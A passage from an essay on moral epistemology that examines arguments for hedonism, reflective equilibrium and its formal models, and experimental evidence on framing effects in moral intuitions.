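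Carlsmith's objection shows only that acquaintance with pain is not enough to establish that pain is bad. That belief then has to count as an intuition, though an unusually good one, since hardly anyone gives it up after reflection.

### From one's own pain to everyone's

Even if introspection shows someone that her present pain is bad, she cannot introspect anyone else's pain. Sinhababu argues that she can still know that other people's pain is bad, because two experiences that are exactly alike have the same intrinsic properties. If seeing a lemon is a bright experience for her, it is also a bright experience for anyone who sees it exactly the same way. Likewise, if her pain is bad, so is any pain exactly like it. Rawlette adds in her dissertation that it would be arbitrary to count the badness of some people's experiences and ignore that of others. Rawlette told 80,000 Hours that people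 naturally give more weight to themselves and those close to them, and that someone who believes suffering is objectively bad has a reason to correct for this.

This reasoning works if introspection reveals that pain is bad, period, but it may reveal only that pain is bad for the person who has it. In that case, the generalisation shows only that other people's pain is bad for them, which an egoist already accepts. He denies that their pain gives him any reason to act, and he may say that this is no more arbitrary than caring more about his own children than about strangers. Carlsmith notes that egoism is still possible even if pleasure and pain are the only sources of reasons.

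However, the egoist cannot introspect the pain he will feel next week. If he has a reason to prevent only the pain he can introspect, he has no reason to visit the dentist today to prevent next week's pain. Carlsmith mentions an extreme egoism like this, on which each person at each moment should care only about their experience at that moment. Few people would accept it. Most egoists would say that next week's pain matters because it will be theirs, but they don't learn this by feeling pain. Like the claim that everyone's pain matters, it is a further claim about which pains matter to whom.

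### From "bad" to "the only thing that is bad"

Hedonists hold that unpleasant experience is the only thing that is bad in itself. The acquaintance argument supports this only if there is also a reason to reject other values. Being more certain that pain is bad than that other things are bad does not show that only pain is bad, just as being more certain of a headache than of rain outside does not show that it isn't raining.

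Sinhababu uses an argument from disagreement to move from the claim that pain is bad to the claim that only pain is bad. He argues that there has been so much moral disagreement, and therefore so much error, that most of the processes that produce moral beliefs must be unreliable. One of his examples is the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as part of a happy ending. He concludes that people should keep only the moral beliefs that come from a reliable process, and the only such process he knows of is introspection of pleasure and pain.

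Even if this argument succeeds, it only makes other values doubtful. Sinhababu accepts this in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, where he says hedonists should doubt other moral facts rather than deny them. But *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* draws the stronger conclusion that pleasure is probably the only good thing. If an unreliable witness says there was a second man in the car, his word gives us little reason to believe it, but his unreliability doesn't make it probable that the driver was alone.

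The argument also depends on how broadly one describes a process. Sinhababu treats ordinary moral intuition as one process and introspection as another. Huemer's distinction between formal principles and verdicts on cases would divide intuitions into different groups, some of which might contain much less disagreement. People also disagree about whether pleasure is good, since some think sexual pleasure is bad. Sinhababu attributes such beliefs to disgust or guilt rather than introspection, but a person who feels disgust may not be able to tell whether disgust or introspection produced her belief.

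Rawlette rejects other values because she cannot see how anyone could know about them. But she told 80,000 Hours that she feels strongly drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has value beyond the pleasure it brings. She suspects her attraction to this idea is only a strong preference, though she admits that human understanding may be too limited to rule out such value.

### Whether extreme suffering outweighs everything else

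Someone who accepts other values may still think that extreme suffering outweighs them. In *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik describes this as his strongest moral conviction. He thinks that mild pleasure for about 100 people could outweigh mild pain for one. But when he imagines someone burning alive, he feels that it would take billions of years of happiness to outweigh one minute of it, if any amount could.

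Carl Shulman, whose objection Tomasik discusses, thinks the limits of human experience may bias this conviction. A deadly injury reduces an animal's chances of reproducing far more than a single sexual encounter increases them, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Differently designed minds could perhaps feel pleasures as intense as the pain of torture. Shulman suspects that Tomasik would be less pessimistic if he had experienced both extremes.

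Tomasik accepts that such pleasures are probably possible and that his conviction may well come from the limits of his brain, but he does not see this as a reason to give the conviction up. He argues that all human values have contingent causes. For example, people may value variety only because boredom led their ancestors to explore, and most would keep valuing it after learning this. He also argues that experiencing extreme happiness would do more than inform him. It would change what he wants, because happiness, in his view, largely consists of wanting one's present state to continue. He compares the experience to a pill that makes people want to murder, which Gandhi would refuse.

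This defence works better if Tomasik's conviction is a commitment than if it is evidence about value. He says that people choose which of their biases to keep, and if so, there may be no fact for him to be wrong about. But if there is a fact about how much happiness it would take to outweigh torture, Shulman's point weakens Tomasik's comparison of the two, because he has experienced only one side at anything like full strength. It doesn't weaken his belief that torture is terrible. Tomasik is right that the proposed test would not be neutral, but experiencing suffering isn't neutral either. He thinks his own horror may come partly from a painful illness he had as a teenager, and the illness may also have changed what he cares about.

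### How far reports of pain can be trusted

People's reports that they are currently in serious pain are hard to doubt. Sinhababu points out that even the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a prominent sceptic about introspection, accepts that people can tell whether they are in serious pain. But comparisons between long experiences also depend on memory.

In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published an experiment in which 32 men each put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds, during which the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Some men had the short trial first and others the long one. When the experimenters asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one, although it contained all the pain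 of the short one and more.

Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found a similar pattern in hospital patients. In their 1996 study, 154 patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later ratings of their total pain closely followed their pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length made almost no difference to the later ratings, which is called duration neglect.

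That study could only show a correlation, so Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz ran a randomised trial with 682 patients, published in 2003. For half of them, the doctors briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant than the others did (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale). They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy.

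These studies show that memories of pain are unreliable about its total amount. The researchers used the ratings from each moment as their standard, so the findings do not show that people misjudge pain while they feel it. If the badness of pain adds up from moment to moment, as Rawlette believes, the men who chose the long trial chose the worse option. But someone who thinks it matters in itself how an experience ends could defend their choice. The findings are a problem for comparisons like Tomasik's, which weigh a minute of agony against billions of years of happiness. Memory barely reflects the difference between 4 minutes and 69, so it is a poor guide to how much such lengths of time should count.

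People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia recognise pain but do not mind it. In 1988 the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, all with damage to the insula, a part of the brain. They could feel painful stimuli but did not pull away or show normal distress. On the usual interpretation, the sensation of pain is separate from its unpleasantness, and these patients have only the sensation. If so, experiencing the sensation alone does not reveal anything bad. Hedonists can accept this, because they think the badness of pain lies in its unpleasantness.

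It is less clear what unpleasantness is. Tomasik thinks that suffering is essentially the wish for one's present state to end, so he does not count pain in asymbolia as suffering. On this view, a person in agony is aware of her own desperate wish for the pain to stop. Rawlette thinks the person is also aware of a quality that justifies the wish. Pain asymbolia cannot settle this disagreement, because the patients lack both the unpleasantness and the wish.

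## Reflective equilibrium as a method of correction

If Carlsmith is right, feeling pain does not by itself show that pain is bad, so even the belief that pain is bad is not secure enough to serve as a test for all other moral beliefs. People can still test their moral beliefs against one another. Most moral philosophers do this using reflective equilibrium, in which they may revise any judgement or principle.

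### From Goodman to Daniels

The method began in logic, when the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) what justifies the rules people reason by, including the rules of induction, which take them from observed cases to unobserved ones. People usually defend an inference by showing that it follows accepted rules. Goodman thought they can defend the rules only by showing that the rules fit the inferences they accept. For example, the rule that whatever has always happened will go on happening would let a man of 90 conclude that he will wake up every morning forever. Nobody accepts that inference, so the rule needs amending. If an inference breaks a rule that people refuse to amend, they reject the inference instead. The handbook chapter *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022) points out that Goodman admitted this was circular but did not think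 the circle was vicious.

Rawls proposed something similar for ethics in his 1951 article *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He started from the judgements of competent judges, meaning reasonable, well-informed and sympathetic people, and looked for principles that would lead to the same judgements.

John Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he sought to justify principles for the basic institutions of a society. He asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. He then compared these principles with considered judgements. He treated some judgements, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as provisional fixed points that any acceptable principle should match. He was less sure how a society should distribute wealth,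 so he was more willing to follow the principles on that question. When the principles and judgements conflicted, he would change either the judgements or the conditions of the imaginary choice.

In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels developed Rawls's brief remarks into a general method for choosing between moral theories. He stressed the role of background theories, which are theories about other subjects that bear on the choice. For instance, Rawls assumed that people are separate in a way that stops a benefit to one from making up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit argued that the boundaries between people matter much less than this, which makes utilitarian trade-offs easier to accept. A theory of what a person is can therefore support one moral theory over another.

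Daniels also required background theories to have some support of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with the example of a woman who judges that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle to that effect. She defends the principle by arguing that people should be badly off only through their own free choices, and that nobody makes free choices. If she denies free choice only because she already thinks nobody should be very badly off, she is counting the same judgement twice.

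### The method in a worked case

Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate the method with an imaginary woman, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She starts out convinced that hard work deserves a reward and that society should tax people and companies to provide a good life for everyone. She thinks that nobody's chances in life should depend on who their parents are, and that nobody should be poor when there is enough for all. She also believes that people should not interfere with someone's economic choices unless those choices harm others, and that the economic system of the United States is unjust.

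Oona first filters these judgements. She sets aside her condemnation of the American system because she suspects that it comes only from envy of the very rich or from not understanding how the system works. She then looks for principles that would explain the rest and finds two candidates. The utilitarian one requires the distribution that produces the most well-being in the long run. The other, which resembles Rawls's theory, requires fair and equal opportunities and lets people keep what they deserve under rules that bring the greatest economic benefit to the worst-off.

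She then looks for conflicts. Extra money does more good for the poor than for the rich, so the utilitarian principle supports her view about taxes. But it could require society to take away what people have earned, or override their choices, whenever this would increase total well-being. The Rawlsian principle fits her views about work and choice better. However, it guarantees only a good start in life, so some people could still become poor through their own decisions.

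Oona widens her search to her background beliefs, one of which supports the utilitarian principle. She thinks that prior causes determine everything people do, so nobody is responsible for anything, which would mean that nobody deserves a reward. If she gave up her judgements about reward and choice, the utilitarian principle would fit everything that remained. But she is more confident about ethics than about metaphysics, and she comes across an argument that people can be entitled to their earnings without deserving them. So she adopts the Rawlsian principle instead, replaces "deserve" with "are entitled to", and decides that taxes should pay for education and healthcare rather than guarantee everyone a good life. Either outcome would have been coherent, and she chose between them according to how confident she was in each of her beliefs.

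### Narrow, wide and radical versions

Because Oona considered rival principles and a theory about free will, she was looking for a wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, she would only have looked for principles that fitted her original convictions and smoothed out a few irregularities. Rawls described the narrow version but did not endorse it. It can help people understand what they already think, but it gives them little reason to question a prejudice that affects most of their judgements. In its ideal form, the wide version considers every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Nobody can do this, and Rawls compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals.

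The philosopher Michael DePaul defends a radical version of reflective equilibrium, in which a person's original judgements have no priority over later ones. Someone might read Marx or Nietzsche and come to reject most of what she used to believe, and DePaul counts this as a legitimate result. But Catherine Elgin thinks that original judgements deserve a presumption in their favour, because otherwise people could make their beliefs coherent by disregarding whatever did not fit.

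In practice the difference is small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls accepted that reflection might radically change a person's sense of justice, and that Elgin lets people give up an original judgement when they have a reason to. The remaining disagreement is whether a judgement has any weight merely because a person started with it.

### Whether to filter judgements first

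Rawls's filter admits only considered judgements. It excludes intuitions because of the conditions in which they arise, not because they are immediate, so many immediate intuitions qualify. For example, someone who calmly reads about the footbridge case and knows none of the people involved may be certain at once that pushing the man is wrong.

Some philosophers think that reflective equilibrium excludes too many judgements at the start. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person will probably later reject a judgement she has little confidence in, but that this is no reason to ignore it from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right views who feels hesitant sympathy for equality and liberty. If he leaves out every judgement he is unsure of, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind. Daniels noted that excluding judgements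 people make while upset may also assume an answer to a moral question. Someone could reply, for example, that anger helps people recognise injustice.

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, propose leaving such questions to background theories. Evidence about when intuitions go wrong would then enter the process with everything else, and people would use it to decide which judgements to give up. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also argues that the method is more plausible without Rawls's filter.

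Other philosophers think the filter excludes too little. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that people should start only from judgements that are already justified. Defenders of the method object that nobody can tell which judgements are justified without considering the relevant theories, and that considering those theories is the point of the method.

Beisbart and Brun observe that people can start from things they remember or from conclusions they reached in an earlier inquiry, as well as from intuitions. Some intuitions should be left out because the person does not believe them, as with the act consequentialist's intuition about the organ donor.

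Reflective equilibrium also requires deciding whose judgements should count. Rawls considered only those of the author and the reader. But a philosopher's judgements about cases may already reflect her theories, which would make them a poor test of those theories. The political theorist Alice Baderin therefore suggests using the public's judgements about particular cases. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit went further in a book on social disadvantage, interviewing disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revising their theory in response. Using other people's judgements reduces the influence of philosophical training, but it also changes the method, because a philosopher can't revise those judgements as she can her own.

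### A formal model of the trade-offs

Descriptions of the method rarely specify whether a principle or a judgement should change when the two conflict. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a mathematical model in which a score decides this. The model contains a fixed list of sentences about a topic, with their negations and the logical relations between them. A person's position consists of the judgements she accepts and a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. The score combines three measures, each of which is 1 at best:

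- **Account** is how well the theory's implications match the judgements. It falls if the theory contradicts a judgement, leaves one unexplained or implies something the person does not accept.
- **Systematicity** is high if a few principles have many implications.
- **Faithfulness** is how far the person has kept the judgements she started with. She can add new ones without any penalty.

The score is a weighted sum of the three:

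score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness, where *a* + *s* + *f* = 1

Faithfulness equals 1 − (*d*/*n*)², where *n* is the number of questions on the list and *d* is the number of starting judgements that the person has dropped or reversed. Small departures from the starting judgements therefore reduce it only slightly. With seven questions, dropping one judgement reduces faithfulness by about 0.02, and dropping three reduces it by about 0.18.

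A computer program begins with a set of judgements and finds the theory that scores highest with them. It then finds the judgements that score highest with that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the program always stops, because there are only finitely many combinations of theory and judgements and every change raises the score. It can still miss the best combination, since it never changes the theory and the judgements at the same time. It found a combination with the highest possible score in 95% of one set of 500 simulations and 88% of a second set of 500.

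In one example, a person starts with four judgements, one of which contradicts another. A single principle explains three of the four, so the program adopts that principle and drops the judgement that does not fit. In another example, two incompatible principles fit the starting judgements equally well, and the program ends up with one of them by chance.

The importance of the weights is easiest to see in a toy example with invented scores. Its three starting judgements come from Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*:

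1. A bystander may throw the switch, so that the trolley kills one workman instead of five.
2. A bystander must not push the man off the bridge to save the five.
3. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.

Theory A has one simple principle, that people must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. It explains the judgements about the bridge and the judge but requires dropping the judgement about the switch. Theory B adds Thomson's exemption for people who redirect an existing threat without infringing anyone's rights. It keeps all three judgements but is more complicated. To keep the arithmetic simple, faithfulness here means the share of starting judgements that survive.

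| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Faithfulness | 0.67 | 1 |
| Score with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | **0.91** | 0.73 |
| Score with weights 0.35, 0.20, 0.45 | 0.83 | **0.90** |

The weights are in the same order as the measures. Theory A wins with the first set, which Beisbart and colleagues used in their own examples, and theory B wins with the second. If the weight of account stays at 0.35, theory A wins whenever systematicity has a weight above about 0.30. The result depends only on how much simplicity matters compared with keeping one's original judgements, and not on anyone overlooking a fact or making a mistake in logic. Thomson defended a view like theory B in 1985 but gave it up in *Turning the Trolley* (2008), where she concluded that the bystander may not throw the switch.

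Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. Brandt's complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative is therefore correct for some weights and wrong for others. Someone can accept the method without having a view on how far an intuition, such as the reluctance to push, should give way to a simple principle.

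### What simulations show about starting points

Freivogel used the model to study whether people who start with different judgements end up agreeing. He generated 13,000 random patterns of logical relations among seven sentences and their negations, with two random sets of starting judgements for each. He examined only the runs that ended in a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies exactly the judgements the person accepts and no other position scores higher. About half of the 26,000 runs reached one.

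Of these successful runs, 77% had only one possible end point. The rest could end in several places, depending on random choices between equally good adjustments. Of the 2,444 pairs of people who each had a single end point, only 27% had the same one. But the share of pairs whose positions could both be true rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end.

In another set of simulations, Freivogel tried every possible set of starting judgements on 30 patterns of logical relations. For a typical pattern, about 870 starting sets reached a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. This counts against the suspicion that people simply end up with whatever they started with. But in all 30 patterns, each sentence was part of some equilibrium, and so was its negation, so a person could defend either one from a suitable starting point.

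These results are limited because the simulated people never hear each other's arguments and their sentences have no content. Freivogel also chose the weights (0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness) because they often produced full equilibria, not because there was independent evidence for them. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) compares four versions of the model but draws no general conclusion about how well they perform, because the results depend so much on the weights and the number of sentences. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a separate model in which every individual is sure to reach an equilibrium, but finds it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of them. Simulations cannot predict how far real people would agree,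 but they show that people can all follow the procedure correctly and still disagree.

### Whether coherence makes beliefs credible

Brandt objected that a coherent set of beliefs may be no more than a coherent fiction. If a person's starting judgements have no credibility, it is hard to see how making them fit together could give them any.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that the justification comes from the process, in which people learn more about their judgements and change some of them. Someone who has compared rival principles and removed contradictions is usually in a better position than someone who has not. But this does not fully answer Brandt, because false beliefs can support each other just as well as true ones. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give the example of a person whose prejudiced belief that one job candidate is better than another fits perfectly with everything else she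 believes, including that she isn't prejudiced.

They think that defenders of the method should accept Brandt's point. On the version they prefer, considered judgements have some credibility of their own, and coherence increases it. Huemer's example of robbery witnesses illustrates how this could work. When two witnesses report the same number plate, their agreement is good evidence only because each had some chance of seeing the plate correctly. Likewise, if considered judgements are at least somewhat reliable, comparing them can expose individual errors. This is a better answer than Scanlon's, but reflective equilibrium then works only if intuitions are reliable to some degree, so it cannot replace an inquiry into how reliable they are.

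Kelly and McGrath object to the method by imagining someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. She may be calm and confident and have nothing to gain, so her judgement passes Rawls's filter. If she also keeps it through all her later adjustments, she reaches reflective equilibrium while still holding a plainly unreasonable belief.

The philosopher Yuri Cath replies that a single such judgement would not survive, because it would conflict with nearly everything else she believed about killing. To keep it, she would need many other perverse judgements and probably some very odd background theories. Cath thinks it is less clear in that case that she is unreasonable rather than just badly mistaken.

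Cath is probably right about a single aberrant judgement, but the more realistic danger is a whole society whose beliefs support each other. A slaveholder in the American South could have combined his belief in slavery with false theories about race and with readings of the Bible that most of his neighbours shared. He could have removed every contradiction he noticed without questioning slavery.

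Kauppinen and Hirvelä respond by claiming less for the method. They compare Anna, who has carefully tested her belief in random killing against her other beliefs, with Bella, who holds the same belief without ever having examined it. Both are wrong and neither is justified in her belief, but only Anna has inquired responsibly. On this view, reflective equilibrium is the best available way to conduct a moral inquiry, but completing it does not guarantee justified beliefs.

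### Several equilibria

Oona could have ended up a utilitarian. Rawls accepted that even one person might reach different equilibria, depending on where she starts and how her reflection goes. Critics conclude that the outcome is arbitrary. If two people reach conflicting conclusions by the same method, the method does not seem to give either of them a reason to think that she is right.

Scanlon denies that reaching an equilibrium automatically justifies anyone's principles. He advises two people who disagree to retrace their reasoning to find where they diverged. They may have started from different judgements or considered different principles, and one of them may now see a mistake. If neither does, both positions may be equally justified, which Scanlon regards as pluralism rather than relativism.

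This answers the charge that the method permits any conclusion, because people can criticise each step that led to an equilibrium. It is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether to push the man. If two people diverged in the way the toy example describes, they would find only that one of them cares more about simple theories, and neither would have a mistake to correct.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä worry more about people who start from the same judgements and still reach different views, because many versions of the method have no rules for making adjustments. Taken literally, such a version would even allow a person to reach equilibrium just by coming to believe, falsely, that her judgements and principles agree. They conclude that the method is too permissive to justify beliefs unless its defenders add principled limits on how people may revise their convictions.

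### Whether the method is empty

Defenders of reflective equilibrium often agree with critics of moral intuitions. When Singer argues that the reluctance to push the man off the footbridge is an evolved emotional response with no moral authority, a defender can accept this as a background theory and revise her judgement that pushing him is wrong. She can also accept evidence that the order in which cases are presented influences even professional philosophers' judgements, and revise hers accordingly. Singer objects that a method that can accommodate every criticism in this way is close to vacuous. Raz goes further and concludes that it is not a method in moral philosophy, since people who use it must still rely on the usual arguments about which theories and ways of arguing are best.

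Scanlon thinks this charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds, because the method still forbids treating any class of judgements as justified before the process begins or excluding any class of considered judgements from it. Singer's own 1974 proposal breaks both rules. He suggested that people might do best to forget all their particular moral judgements and start again from axioms as close to self-evident as possible.

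Beisbart and Brun add that other general theories of justification leave just as much open. Reliabilists, for example, hold that beliefs are justified if they come from reliable processes, but they do not have to list those processes.

These replies show that the method has some content, but not enough to settle the footbridge dispute. A follower of Thomson and a follower of Singer could both include the reluctance to push among their starting judgements, consider the same evidence about its origin, and still disagree about how much the reluctance should count.

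### How much an intuition counts on its own

People who use reflective equilibrium still treat intuitions as evidence. A principle, however elegant, affects the process only if the person using the method comes to find it convincing. Critics of the method rely on intuitions too. Beisbart and Brun point out that Singer, for example, describes some basic moral principles as "rational intuitions".

The dispute with intuitionists is therefore about how much an intuition counts before anyone has compared it with other beliefs. Intuitionists think an intuition can justify a belief by itself, whereas strict defenders of reflective equilibrium hold that no moral belief is fully justified unless it fits with the person's other beliefs. The version Kauppinen and Hirvelä prefer lies between these views, since it gives considered judgements some credibility of their own. In practice, it is close to Huemer's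 advice to look for a large body of intuitions that fit together.

Intuitionists and defenders of reflective equilibrium still disagree about someone who has a correct intuition and a bad theory. Suppose a woman believes it is wrong for an army to bomb civilians who threaten nobody, but she also accepts a moral theory that permits the bombing. A strict defender of reflective equilibrium has to say that she is not fully justified in condemning it, because her beliefs conflict, while an intuitionist can say that she is. Kauppinen and Hirvelä agree with the intuitionist that she may even know the bombing is wrong. But they add that she does not understand why it is wrong, and that she could not tell from her principles what would have to change for a bombing to be permissible. She would have to revise her theory to work that out.

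## Experiments that change the wording, the order or the day

Whether an intuition can justify a belief before anyone compares it with other beliefs depends partly on how often intuitions go wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument on this question starts from framing effects. In 1996, for example, the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill reported that people were more willing to turn the trolley when the question spoke of saving the five workmen than when it spoke of killing the one. As Demaree-Cotton sets it out, the argument has four premises:

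1. If people form a moral intuition in circumstances where such intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, the intuition is not justified unless they can infer it from something else they believe.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in any circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.

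In many circumstances, therefore, moral intuitions are not justified by themselves. Someone could still be justified in believing it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, but only if her other beliefs supported this one. Sinnott-Armstrong also thinks the evidence casts doubt on moral intuitions in general, including those nobody has tested.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise and rejects the second, because a framing effect can be real and still change very few judgements. She says that a frame determines a person's judgement if changing only the frame would have led the person to an incompatible judgement. On her version of the premise, intuitions are unreliable only if a frame is sufficiently likely to determine them. Sinnott-Armstrong therefore needs evidence that this probability is large, and she objects that he assumed so without estimating it.

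### How many people a frame changes

Demaree-Cotton illustrates her estimate with a 1996 experiment by Haidt and the psychologist Jonathan Baron. In their story, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda that has done 40,000 miles. He knows that a third of the cars from that year break down at 50,000. When Kathy asks him which year's cars were defective, he says 1983, and she buys the car. Participants rated how immoral the lie was in three versions, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Half read the stranger version first and half read the friend version first.

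Of the participants who read about the stranger first, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. The order has no bearing on whether lying to a friend is worse, so Demaree-Cotton concludes that there is a 22% chance that the order determined a given participant's judgement, and a 78% chance that the judgement would have been the same in the other order.

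Demaree-Cotton made the same calculation for the other experiments she could find. Where there was a significant framing effect, between 60% and 96% of judgements would have stayed the same under a different framing, with an average of about 80%. A 20% chance that the framing determined a judgement is well below the 45% probability of error in Sinnott-Armstrong's example, and she is inclined to think that 80% is good enough for a belief to have some initial justification.

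Judgements that survive a change of frame can still be wrong. The 22% is also only a minimum, because people can switch in opposite directions and these switches cancel out in the group totals. Suppose that of every 100 people, *x* would rate the lie to the friend as worse only if they read about the friend first. To produce the gap between 88 and 66, another 22 + *x* people must do so only if they read about the stranger first. The total number who switch is then 22 + 2*x*. Since only 12 people in 100 did not rate the lie to the friend as worse when the stranger came first, *x* can be at most 12. The number who switch can therefore be anything from 22 to 46:

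| Number of people in 100 who rate the lie to the friend as worse | Fewest switches | Most switches |
|---|---|---|
| In both orders | 66 | 54 |
| Only if the stranger comes first | 22 | 34 |
| Only if the friend comes first | 0 | 12 |
| In neither order | 12 | 0 |
| **Total who switch** | **22** | **46** |

Demaree-Cotton assumes that *x* is zero, that is, that order never affects some people in one way and others in the opposite way. But her table includes an experiment in which a change of wording had opposite effects on two groups. The story is about a man who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When the story said "you" instead of "Jim", the share of people who thought shooting was obligatory fell from 53% to 19% among non-philosophers but rose from 9% to 36% among philosophers. A sample with equal numbers from both groups would have shown almost no effect.

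For the same reason, an experiment that finds no framing effect does not show that individuals' judgments are stable. In a 2008 study of the trolley cases by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 46% of people who judged the switch case first approved of pushing the man, compared with 48% of those who judged the footbridge case first. Because these were separate groups, the totals are compatible with anywhere from 2 to 94 people in 100 giving a different answer if the order were reversed, though a number near 94 is very implausible.

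Demaree-Cotton considers the objection that people outside the laboratory may face several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgement, only about half of judgements would escape all three. She replies that nobody had yet studied how frames combine. It is also unclear whether everyone is vulnerable about 20% of the time or 20% of people are vulnerable all the time. She suspects the truth is in between, since research on other kinds of framing finds that personal traits reduce a person's vulnerability without removing it.

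### The average effect of positive and negative wording

The largest review of such experiments is *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, by McDonald, Graves, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2021). It combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in total. Each experiment compared a description in positive terms, such as lives saved, with an equivalent one in negative terms, such as lives lost.

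Most of these experiments are modelled on a problem that Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programmes for fighting it. In one version, the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The programmes are the same in both versions, but 72% of people chose the certain option when told it would save 200, and only 22% when told that 400 would die.

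McDonald and colleagues express the size of the effect as *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average effect in experiments that gave the two versions to separate groups was 0.50. On a question that divides people evenly, a frame with this effect would move support for an option from roughly 40% to 60%.

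The published experiments probably exaggerate the effect. Small experiments with weak results were rarer than expected, and many results fell just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. Journals may have rejected weak results, or researchers may have adjusted their analyses until they reached the threshold. When McDonald and colleagues statistically filled in the experiments that seemed to be missing, *d* fell to 0.22, equivalent to a change from about 46% to 54%.

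They say their review shows that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. They object that she left out many published studies and that her method hides differences between people and between types of intuition. They also deny that a difference between two groups equals the chance that a frame determines a randomly chosen person's judgement. The Mazda example supports this last criticism, since the difference gives only the smallest possible number of switches. But the same limitation applies to their own average of 0.50, which also comes from separate groups. That average is close in size to the average difference of 20 percentage points that she found, and it is smaller after the correction.

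The two reviews also cover largely different experiments. Most of the results in Demaree-Cotton's table concern the order of cases, and she excluded the disease problem because participants choose a programme rather than judge what is right. The disease problem and its variants supply 207 of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario. Their average is therefore good evidence of how people respond to gambles with other people's lives, but much weaker evidence of how people judge lying or cruelty.

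Some intuitionists reply that the two wordings are not equivalent. For example, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which would make the certain option better than it is in the other version. McDonald and colleagues answer that this has to be argued case by case. Demaree-Cotton makes a similar point about the story of the captives, where a reader who imagines doing the shooting herself may think about how it would affect her or whether she could go through with it.

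McDonald and colleagues say that how much error is acceptable depends on the stakes. An unreliable judgement about an imaginary trolley harms nobody, but moral mistakes can divide families or lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. This is reasonable advice about when to double-check an intuition, but it may not support Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion, because it implies that the same intuition could be justified without further support when little is at stake.

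### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can count switches in both directions only if the same people answer both versions. McDonald and colleagues found just 19 articles with such data. The average effect in those articles was 0.67, which cannot be compared with the 0.50 from separate groups because it was calculated by dividing by the spread of individual people's changes instead of the spread of their answers.

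Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect in this way. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements, a narrower claim than Sinnott-Armstrong's original one about moral intuitions in general. When the same people are tested twice, those who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect.

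The way people have to answer can matter as well as the wording. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgements can reverse completely between tasks, such as judging options separately and judging them side by side, even when the same people do both. People who said they trusted their intuitions more were more susceptible to these reversals. According to the paper, these results support the view that people sometimes construct a moral judgement on the spot to suit the task, instead of reporting an opinion they already had.

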